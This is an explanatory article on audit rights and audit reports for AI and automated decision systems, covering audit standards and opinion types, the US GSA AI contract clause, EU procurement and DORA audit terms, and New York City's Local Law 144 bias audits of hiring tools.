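# Audit rights and audit reports for AI and automated decision systems

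## What an audit right is and what an audit report is for

An audit right is a power to obtain evidence about a system and check it against stated criteria. A contract, a law or a voluntary agreement can grant it. For AI and other automated decision systems, the holder might be a city that has bought software for sorting benefit claims, a regulator that supervises a social media platform, or a research group that tests a chatbot before its release. An audit report sets out the auditor's findings for a buyer, a regulator or the public. Having the right does not guarantee a useful report, because the holder may never use it, or the report may rest only on what the company chose to hand over.

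Most audit vocabulary comes from accountants, who check companies' books for investors, and from inspectors who check whether organisations follow their own procedures.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. The criteria are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then draws a conclusion from all the findings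 together.

Accountants who check something other than past financial statements, such as a sustainability report, work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under its definition, the conclusion must raise the confidence of "intended users" other than the party responsible for what is being examined. The work therefore has five parts: a subject, criteria, evidence, an independent judgement, and a reader who relies on that judgement. Accountants may accept the work only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, the readers can see the criteria, and the accountants expect to get the evidence they need. If the client limits the work so tightly that no conclusion could follow, they must refuse it unless the law requires them to accept.

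An invented example shows what goes wrong without these conditions. A council buys a tool that ranks 20,000 benefit claims a year by their risk of error or fraud, and its staff investigate the top 1,000. The contract lets the council inspect the system on reasonable notice. When single parents complain, the council gives notice, and the supplier offers a demonstration on made-up claims. The council asks for last year's rankings and learns that the tool overwrites each score after thirty days. The supplier has complied with the clause, but the council can't find out how the tool ranked last year's claims because the contract didn't require anyone to keep records.

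Suppose the rankings had survived. They show that single parents filed 2,000 of the 20,000 claims and 300 of the top 1,000, so the tool sent 15% of their claims to investigators, compared with just under 4% of everyone else's. The supplier replies that single parents' circumstances change more often and that their claims therefore contain more errors. The council can test this if it kept its investigators' results, but to decide whether the gap is a fault it also needs a rule about how large a gap it will tolerate, and the contract has none. Even if the tool plainly broke such a rule, the council would need the power to withhold payment, demand a repair or leave the contract, because otherwise the supplier could ignore the report.

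### Who audits, and by what right

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In an internal or "first-party" audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a customer or "second-party" audit, a party with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a buyer examining a supplier. If the council in the example hired a university team to inspect the tool, that would still be a customer audit. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both sides, such as a certification body. ISO also includes audits by government agencies and regulators in this category.

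Internal auditors usually have the most access to a system. They can examine source code, training data and model quality before a product ships, and they can warn managers about legal trouble early. But outsiders trust them the least, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that external stakeholders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible and independent.

AI companies have also promised little internal auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents setting out how developers will manage severe risks, and found internal audit almost entirely absent. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under corporate governance procedures that include independent internal audit. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored 25% for promising internal audits of compliance with its own policy. The reviewers marked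 it down because such audits check that staff follow the policy without checking that the policy controls the risk. The grades cover written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse.

The strength of an audit right depends largely on its source. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, so a claimant ranked by the council's tool cannot normally invoke the council's inspection clause. A law can impose audits on organisations that would otherwise refuse them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must conduct them.

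Outside scrutiny of the most capable AI models usually rests on voluntary agreements, which are the least secure basis for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of leading AI developers, describes companies that take part by choice and keep much of the bargaining power over the terms. An evaluator who hopes to get access to a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. The paper presents this as a source of implicit pressure but does not document a case in which it changed a finding.

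### What an auditor can ask to see

An auditor's simplest request is to feed the system inputs and record its outputs. Logs record how the system handled real cases, which may differ from its behaviour in a test. With the developer's test data and scoring rules, an auditor can repeat the developer's measurements. Training data, the examples from which a system learned, may show where a skewed result came from. Documentation covers the design, the intended use and the known limits. Code contains the rules that engineers wrote by hand. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that a model acquires in training and that largely determine how it responds. Staff interviews can show where practice differs from the written procedure.

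Brundage and colleagues list many more items, including board minutes, approval emails, user complaints and records of how a company used its computing power. They also list versions of a model with most of its safeguards switched off. These versions let an auditor test capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

An auditor with black-box access to a system can reach only its inputs and outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, such as weights, code and internal computations, and gray-box access falls between the two. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluations of AI models have had black-box access.

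Someone has to establish that the material an auditor receives is genuine and concerns the right system. The IAASB lets accountants treat documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. Software adds a further difficulty because a supplier can present one configuration for inspection and run another, perhaps unintentionally. A changed filter, a new data source or different instructions can alter a system's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. The auditor therefore needs evidence of which version is in use, and the report needs to name that version.

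### Benchmarks, red-team tests, certificates and company reports

Several other activities produce documents that resemble audit reports. A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of test questions. The score becomes an audit finding only when someone has said beforehand what score is good enough for what purpose, and has checked that the tested system is the one people use. In a red-team test, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The test can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't prove that there are none, because another team with more time might have found one.

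*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who confirm a developer's existing tests, outsiders who apply their own methods, and outsiders who contribute expertise or extra staff. The last group may do excellent work without judging the developer's claims. The paper says that it does not cover broader AI auditing, but accountants make a similar distinction. In what IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks a measurement that someone else made, while in a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring. A reader of an AI audit should want to know which kind of work was done, because an auditor who only rechecks a company's calculations will not notice that the company measured the wrong thing.

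A third-party audit can result in certification. The certifier examines an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if the organisation conforms. The certificate is useful to a reader only to the extent that the standard covers what the reader is worried about. Security certificates are common in the technology industry, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI-specific dangers, such as the theft of model weights, get much less outside attention than conventional computer security. A certificate for sound security management also would not show whether the council's tool treats single parents fairly.

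A company decides what to publish about itself in a transparency report. These reports help auditors by giving them specific claims to check, whereas a vague promise leaves little to verify. But readers have only the company's word that the report is accurate, and some of the most relevant material is too sensitive to publish. An auditor can read the confidential version and state publicly whether the published one is accurate.

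Writers on AI often use the word "audit" for all of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on audits of AI as part of larger systems and asked, among other things, whether the auditor was independent and whether the work systematically followed a standard. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and their criteria varied significantly. More than 66% were concepts or proposals, so the result describes a young research field better than it describes commercial practice. Still, the reviewers concluded that the work resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

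### What financial auditing lends to the field

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its readers. Accountants work with two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion: the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance the practitioner does less and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion takes a weaker form, roughly that nothing came to light to suggest the statement was materially wrong. The difference is easy to miss on the page, but it reflects different work. Under IAASB's rules, an accountant aiming at reasonable assurance must examine the relevant internal controls and establish that they are in place, and asking the staff responsible is not enough. (Brundage and colleagues propose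 a four-step scale for AI, which they call AI Assurance Levels.)

An error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of the people who rely on the report. If the council's tool places a claim two positions too high in the middle of the queue, nobody's decision changes. The same error at position 1,001 sends an investigator to someone's home. Besides size, IAASB lists the number of people affected, whether the error was deliberate and whether it breaks a law. It also warns that many small errors can add up to a material one. In its example, an organisation complies with nine provisions of a law and fails a tenth. No formula can determine whether that organisation complies overall, so the auditor has to judge how much the tenth provision matters. A reader can assess that judgement only if the report explains it.

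Auditors choose an opinion once they know what is wrong or what they could not find out. A positive opinion, which accountants call "unmodified", means that they had enough evidence and found nothing materially wrong. For other opinions, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the current standard from Ireland's audit regulator, bases the choice on whether the auditor had enough evidence and whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial part of the whole, or is fundamental to the reader's understanding.

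| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has the evidence and finds an error | Qualified opinion | Negative ("adverse") opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the whole "except for" a stated matter. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor states that it will not or cannot reach a conclusion. This is not a verdict against the auditee, though readers may well treat it as a warning. Labels vary between regimes. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, auditors of large platforms under the Digital Services Act can find compliance with an obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" is more favourable than a qualified opinion, since it means that the platform complies and the auditor has remarks or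 suggested improvements.

The rules on obstruction may be the most useful thing AI auditing can borrow from financial auditing. If managers restrict an audit after it has begun, in a way likely to prevent a clean opinion, IAASA requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally takes the matter to the people who oversee management and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion, or withdraws if the missing evidence could hide something both material and pervasive. An auditor who cannot withdraw must disclaim an opinion. The report must then give the reasons and say that the auditor "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that they "have been audited". The auditor also may not approve one part of the accounts in the same report. When a supplier refuses to give an AI auditor the logs, the auditor has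 no such procedure to follow unless a contract or a law provides one.

### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing also warns of a conflict of interest that could affect AI audits. The auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to undergo environmental audits. The sample was 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Of these, 233 entered a new system, and the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies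 repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution, which matters most to anyone who hopes audits change behaviour. Because the new system changed several things at once, these headline results do not show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the fear of a second measurement.

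Philanthropy and AI companies both fund AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge. They discuss paying auditors through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy, but don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence. Gujarat's remedy may also be hard to copy. A second team can measure the same plant's emissions against the same legal limit, but a second auditor of an AI system needs the same version of the system, the same access and a written limit.

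## Contracts that let a buyer inspect an AI system

A buyer has its best chance of getting access to inspect an AI system, and a written limit, before it signs the contract, because the supplier has little reason to accept new duties after the sale. Small customers usually take the supplier's standard terms, so the stronger audit clauses tend to come from buyers with unusual bargaining power or a law that supports their demands.

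The US General Services Administration (GSA) has that kind of power because federal agencies buy goods and services through the contracts it negotiates. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause, 552.239-7001, for every contract to buy "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

### What the American draft offered

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) deals largely with who owns the data that agencies put into AI systems, but several of its paragraphs amount to audit rights. It would have required contractors to provide, on request, "existing commercial documentation or disclosures sufficient to demonstrate compliance", including material on how the system makes decisions, how the contractor tests it, how well it performs and what "known biases" it has. The draft listed advertising and endorsements as possible biases. It would also have let the government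 request any other information needed to monitor the system's performance and risks.

The words "existing" and "known" weaken this right. A contractor that has never compared its chatbot's answers in English and Spanish has no existing document or known bias to disclose, while a rival that ran the comparison must disclose what it found. The draft called on contractors to make "commercial efforts" to check outputs regularly against verified facts, but these checks did not have to cover the answers the system gave to the government.

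The draft would have required contractors to report "any confirmed or suspected incident" within 72 hours and then give daily updates. It took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, so contractors would have had to report the theft of an agency's prompts, but probably not a chatbot giving a thousand veterans the wrong filing date. Agencies could have reported such errors through a feedback channel, but the draft set no deadline for fixing them.

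The draft also required a contractor to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a "Service Provider", meaning a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. Before retiring a model, the contractor had to use "reasonable effort" to give the agency "comprehensive concurrent access" to the successor, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency could use that time to run the same cases through both models and compare the answers. The draft did not define "major" or "minor", which favours whoever names the versions. If a change weakened safeguards or made outputs more biased or less truthful, the contractor had to report it within seven days of noticing, so the agency might already have been using the worse system for months.

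The government also reserved the right to run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". This was probably the most valuable right in the draft, because the agency would be testing the version its staff used. The access was still black-box, and nothing in the clause entitled an agency to examine weights or code, interview the contractor's engineers or send in an independent auditor. If the tests went badly, the agency could suspend the system until the contractor fixed the problem.

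One data protection term could also hamper an audit. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete all government data unless the government directed otherwise in writing, and the draft's definition of that data included logs. An agency that wanted to investigate decisions later would have needed to export the logs first.

### The supplier behind the supplier

Contractors objected most to being held responsible for companies they do not control. A typical contractor might sell an agency a document search tool built on a language model that it rents from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agency has no contract with the developer, but the draft made the contractor "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause".

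The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explain why such terms are hard for contractors to meet. The coalition, an association of firms that sell to the government, says that model developers usually keep the inner workings of their models and their own testing methods secret, and that a contractor has no way to force disclosure. Developers also update models continuously, often without the contractor's knowledge, so the contractor cannot give 30 days' notice of a change. The contractor also could not tell that an update had made outputs more biased without running benchmarks constantly.

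The point about disclosure fairly describes who has the bargaining power. The point about benchmarks is weaker, because a contractor can pay to run regular tests on a model it rents. If it doesn't, the agency is unlikely to learn that the model has become worse until users complain.

In August the same association, now named the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, asked for a "safe harbor" in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). This would free a contractor from liability when a model developer refuses to change its terms, disclose information or otherwise cooperate. The request is understandable from the contractor's side, but if a developer refused, the agency would lack the information and have no one to hold responsible for the gap. A contractor could instead list, before the award, the facts its developer withholds, so that the agency could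 choose another bidder or knowingly accept the gap.

Placing all the liability on the contractor gives it a motive to press the developer. In *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) expected many contractors to have to renegotiate with their AI vendors, but warned that the vendors might be unwilling or unable to adapt their standard terms for one customer. They also warned that the clause could shut out smaller companies.

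Contractors also disliked the government's tests. The draft allowed agencies to keep their benchmarks and methods secret, so a contractor could fail a test without ever having seen the standard, then have to pay for the removal of its system. The Coalition for Government Procurement wanted published criteria and a chance to fix problems. Agencies have a reason for secrecy, since a supplier that knows the questions can tune its system to them. They could meet both concerns by publishing what they measure and the pass mark while keeping the test questions private.

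### What became of the draft

GSA revised the proposed clause in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision would cover only large language models that process government data and would assign separate duties to four kinds of company in the supply chain. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. The government would have to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time for a remedy before it could charge a contractor for the cost of removing a system that broke its rules on bias.

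At the end of September, GSA issued the final text of its clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulation that takes effect without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that officials could use the clause immediately in new contracts and, at their discretion, add it to existing ones. It became mandatory on October 19, 2026. As of early December, the clause is in force as agency policy, and the formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

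| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Upstream companies | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractor uses "best efforts" to vet them |
| Government's own tests | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor makes best efforts to provide the tools |
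| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | No more than 25% of the affected order |

The 30-day and 15-day evaluation periods remained, as did the seven-day notice of harmful changes. But Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points to a weaker rule for models that an outside developer retires. The contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once available. Zava cites Anthropic's September 30 notice to developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later. A contractor that spent the first five weeks choosing and installing a replacement would have left its customer 26 days to compare the two models.

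*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a contractor must now show it has managed its suppliers by passing the clause's terms down to them, collecting written attestations and documenting its own checks. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, a broader duty than reporting security incidents. This is a workable way to oversee suppliers, although an attestation is only the supplier's word and the agency still can't inspect the supplier. The final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data, which seems to include a developer that runs the model on its own servers but not one whose published model runs on the contractor's servers.

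The criteria got worse in one respect, because they no longer list the "unbiased AI principles" that an executive order requires agencies to apply when they buy AI. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA cut the list from earlier drafts after complaints but kept the contractor's duty to document, on request, how it tests for those principles. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that an auditor would have difficulty interpreting. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what it meant.

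### Templates for smaller public buyers

Few public bodies can write their own terms like GSA's, but they can attach the European Commission's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI procurement to an ordinary contract. The Commission's community of public buyers updated the clauses in March 2025. One version follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers other systems. The high-risk version requires the supplier to cooperate with an audit by the public body or someone acting for it. The supplier must also help the body explain individual results, including which factors mattered most and what change in the input would have led to a different outcome.

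A person who has lost a benefit may find that explanation more useful than anything in the American clause, which GSA designed around the purchasing agency's needs. For systems that work in several steps, GSA's final text requires a summary of the recorded steps, but Zava notes GSA's warning that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The European template leaves payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches the clauses and does nothing more may have the right to an audit but no stated consequence for a failed audit.

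The GovAI Coalition is a network of American local governments that grew out of work by the City of San José in 2023. It publishes a standard vendor agreement and an "AI FactSheet", on which the vendor describes its training and test data, its performance measures and the conditions in which the system works poorly. A town of 50,000 people has little hope of getting this information on its own, but a vendor that has filled in the form for one city can reuse it for the next. The vendor supplies the FactSheet's contents itself. They are more useful to an auditor if the contract treats them as promises, because a false figure is then a breach.

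### What the law obliges banks to obtain

The strongest audit right in any of these contracts comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial stability law that has applied since January 17, 2025. The act sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Article 30 adds stricter terms when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. These contracts must set precise performance targets and give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", including the right to copy relevant documents on site. Other contract terms may not restrict these rights.

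The law covers large language models provided as a hosted service, although it does not mention them by name. A model that screens a bank's payments for fraud would probably support a critical function, but a tool that drafts the bank's advertisements probably would not. This would be true even if the advertisements were misleading, because the test is how important the function is to the firm, not how much harm it could do to customers.

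Article 30 also strengthens banks' bargaining position. A large cloud company can refuse one bank access to its premises and lose only that customer, but when every bank in the EU must obtain the same term, a company that refuses loses the whole market for critical functions. In 2025 the Commission adopted rules that require subcontractors supporting critical functions to grant the same rights of access and audit. GSA's contractors have no comparable law to cite when they negotiate with a model developer.

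Hundreds of banks can't each inspect the same data centre, so the EU's rules allow pooled audits. Several customers of one supplier agree on a scope, appoint a joint team, share the bill and each receive the results. European banks and insurers already audit large cloud providers this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The supplier hosts one visit instead of many, and the customers can afford more specialised auditors. A joint team examines what the customers have in common, such as the supplier's security and its procedure for releasing updates. It will not find faults in the instructions one bank gives the model or the customer data it supplies, so each bank still has to test its own configuration.

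A firm can also rely on a certificate, or on an audit report that the supplier commissioned. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommend that AI buyers obtain the supplier's report or certification and review it for gaps that matter to their own use. The EU's rules for financial firms are stricter. For critical functions, the firm must check that the certificate covers the systems and controls it depends on, that the certifier is competent and that the findings are current. It must also be able to request a wider scope and keep the right to inspect for itself, and it may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

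### Why suppliers limit audits

Suppliers have good reasons to resist open-ended inspection. Many customers share the same machines, so an auditor who looks through one customer's logs may come across another's data. Article 30 lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A detailed report on a system's weaknesses would also help an attacker. Suppliers fear for their trade secrets too, particularly if the auditor also advises a competitor.

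Inspections are also expensive for the supplier. If a supplier has 5,000 customers and each sends an auditor for two days a year, hosting them takes 10,000 working days, or more than forty full-time employees. The supplier passes that expense on to buyers through its prices. For a cheap, low-stakes tool, a certificate and the buyer's own tests may be all the scrutiny worth paying for.

Suppliers can also fairly object to being blamed for their customers' choices. A buyer may feed a system worse data than the contract described, or ignore its instructions for use. These objections are reasons to control who inspects the system, how often, and what they must keep confidential, but they don't justify promising a level of performance that the buyer has no way to check.

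### Writing a clause that works

Suppose a housing authority receives 100,000 repair requests a year. Of these, 4,000 are for urgent problems such as gas leaks, failed heating in winter or exposed wiring. The authority buys a tool that sorts requests into urgent and routine. The vendor promises "95% accuracy" and grants "reasonable audit rights".

In its first year the tool catches 1,500 of the urgent requests and misses 2,500. It also marks 1,500 routine requests as urgent. That makes 4,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, so the tool is 96% accurate and the vendor has kept its promise. A tool that marked every request as routine would also have been 96% accurate. The contract needed a metric that reflects what the authority cares about, such as the share of urgent requests that the tool catches (37.5% here), and a limit on false alarms so that the vendor can't pass by marking everything urgent.

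The contract should call for testing the tool on a random sample of the authority's own requests, which the authority's inspectors label without seeing the tool's answers. If the vendor picks the cases, it may pick easy ones. If the authority checks only requests that the tool marked urgent, it will never see the urgent ones the tool missed. The sample also has to be large. A random thousand requests would contain only about 40 urgent ones, and a tool that truly catches the promised 95% would catch 90% or fewer of them about one time in seven by chance. The vendor could reasonably dispute a failure on that evidence. With 400 urgent requests, the same tool would almost never score 90% or lower. To find that many, the authority would have to label about 10,000 random requests, so the parties should agree on the sample size and who does the labelling before they sign.

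The audit right has to cover everything that affects the system's results: the model, the vendor's instructions to it, any filter that discards duplicate requests, and the vendor's process for approving updates. An audit of the model alone would miss, for example, a filter that discarded a second, more urgent report of the same gas leak.

Suppose the contract has a good metric but no rule on logs. In January the tool misses a run of heating failures, and in June the authority sends an auditor. The vendor replaced the model in March, and the new one catches 96% of urgent requests. The authority still has January's requests and results, but nobody recorded which version of the model and instructions produced them, and the vendor has deleted the old version. The vendor says a temporary fault in the authority's web form garbled the requests, and the auditor can't rule that out. For each decision,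 the log should hold the request as the tool received it, the answer, the time, the version of the model and its instructions, and any correction by staff. The vendor should keep the logs for longer than the period in which the authority can bring a claim, and hand over a copy before the contract ends.

An annual audit would suit this tool, with extra audits for events that can't wait. The contract could name those events: an injury after a missed request, a new major version, a change of model supplier, or a sudden fall in the share of requests that the tool marks urgent. Specific triggers protect the vendor from inspection demands during every billing dispute, and they spare the authority an argument about whether its request is "reasonable".

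The authority should be free to use its own staff or appoint an outside auditor. The vendor may object to a competitor or to someone with a financial interest in the result, but a general veto would let the vendor reject auditors until a lenient one was proposed. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement that protects code and other customers' data. The agreement should not cover the measured result, because the authority may need to tell tenants or other housing authorities that the tool missed most emergencies.

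The authority would normally pay for routine audits, and the vendor would pay for a repeat test after a failure. In either case, the fee should not depend on the finding. The vendor should provide a set number of staff hours without charge, because otherwise it could charge so much for its cooperation that nobody would use the clause.

If the vendor rents its model from a developer, the authority has the same upstream problem as GSA, but the problem is less serious for an accuracy audit. The vendor can record every request it sends to the developer and every answer it receives, and the auditor can measure accuracy from those records without seeing the weights. The contract can require the vendor to log the developer's version numbers and pass on retirement notices within days. The developer's cooperation matters more when the auditor wants to know why the tool fails, for example whether its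 training data contained few requests written in broken English.

The clause also needs a specific remedy. Suppose the auditor finds that the tool catches 80% of urgent requests instead of the promised 95%, and the contract obliges the vendor only to "use reasonable efforts to improve". The vendor can promise to look into it while the authority keeps paying. The authority could sue, but it would have to prove what the shortfall had cost. A better clause gives the vendor 30 days to correct the fault and pass a new test, and cuts the fee until it does. After a second failure, the authority may leave without penalty, and the vendor must keep the service running until a replacement takes over. Throughout, staff should read the requests that the tool marks as routine, and the contract should specify who pays them.

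## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Job applicants have no contract with the company whose software ranks them, so they can't negotiate an audit clause as a housing authority can. New York City gave them some protection through Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021 and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, no other jurisdiction in the world had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

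### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it starts using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

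The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A résumé scanner that determines who gets an interview falls under the law even if managers make the final hiring decision. The law does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

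The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for having it audited, although a vendor may arrange an audit and share it with its customers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and the organisations with the most to lose from a bad result can still choose and pay them. Polluting plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment there.

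An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does a missing notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. The paper notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

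### How auditors calculate bias

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor starts with the selection rate:

selection rate = members of a group who advance ÷ members of the group who applied

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The auditor then compares each group with the most-selected group:

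impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, and the men's is 1.00. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must report the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission.

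American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule" to interpret such figures. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. To reach 0.8 in the example, the tool would have to advance 240 women. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, however, so the employer may publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool. One of the City of New York's own illustrations of an audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. (The illustration includes only 12 Asian women, and with so few people one or two scores can change the ratio a great deal.)

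According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any particular action after a bad result, but federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. The agency enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify, and passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. This division is defensible because a low ratio may have an innocent explanation that another body is better placed to examine. However, an employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 while breaking a law against discrimination.

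Tools that give each applicant a score need a different calculation. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and works out each group's scoring rate:

scoring rate = members of a group who score above the median ÷ members of the group who received a score

A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate (the share of its members who score above the median) divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this measure because employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the employer can lawfully publish the 1.00.

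The law also doesn't require auditors to check a tool's validity, meaning whether people with high scores go on to do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless to an employer, but with enough applicants, all its impact ratios would be close to 1.00. Auditors don't have to check accuracy either, such as whether the software read the résumés correctly.

The city also doesn't require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that links this gap to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules. The omission of age matters because the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, alleged age discrimination. The city describes its requirements as a minimum that auditors can exceed, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required groups.

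### What a missing report means

Shortly after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. *Null Compliance* describes a more systematic search about five months into enforcement, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

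The researchers couldn't tell which employers the law covered, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke it. An employer whose report they didn't find might not use an automated hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or have done the audit and withheld the results to avoid legal trouble. An employer without a notice on its website might have emailed the notice to candidates, which the law allows.

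The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that the public can confirm that some employers comply but cannot establish that the rest do not. The 18 reports would represent 36% of the employers using covered tools if 50 of the 391 employers used them, but only 6% if 300 did. The students' search cannot show how many did.

Employers have so much discretion because the law's coverage depends on how much weight they give a tool. Suppose two banks buy the same résumé-scoring software. One interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The law does not apply to the other, because its recruiters give the score no more weight than their own reading of the résumé. An outsider can't tell from a website how much weight each bank gives the score. Recruiters at the second bank may also follow the score nearly every time, even if the written policy requires equal weight.

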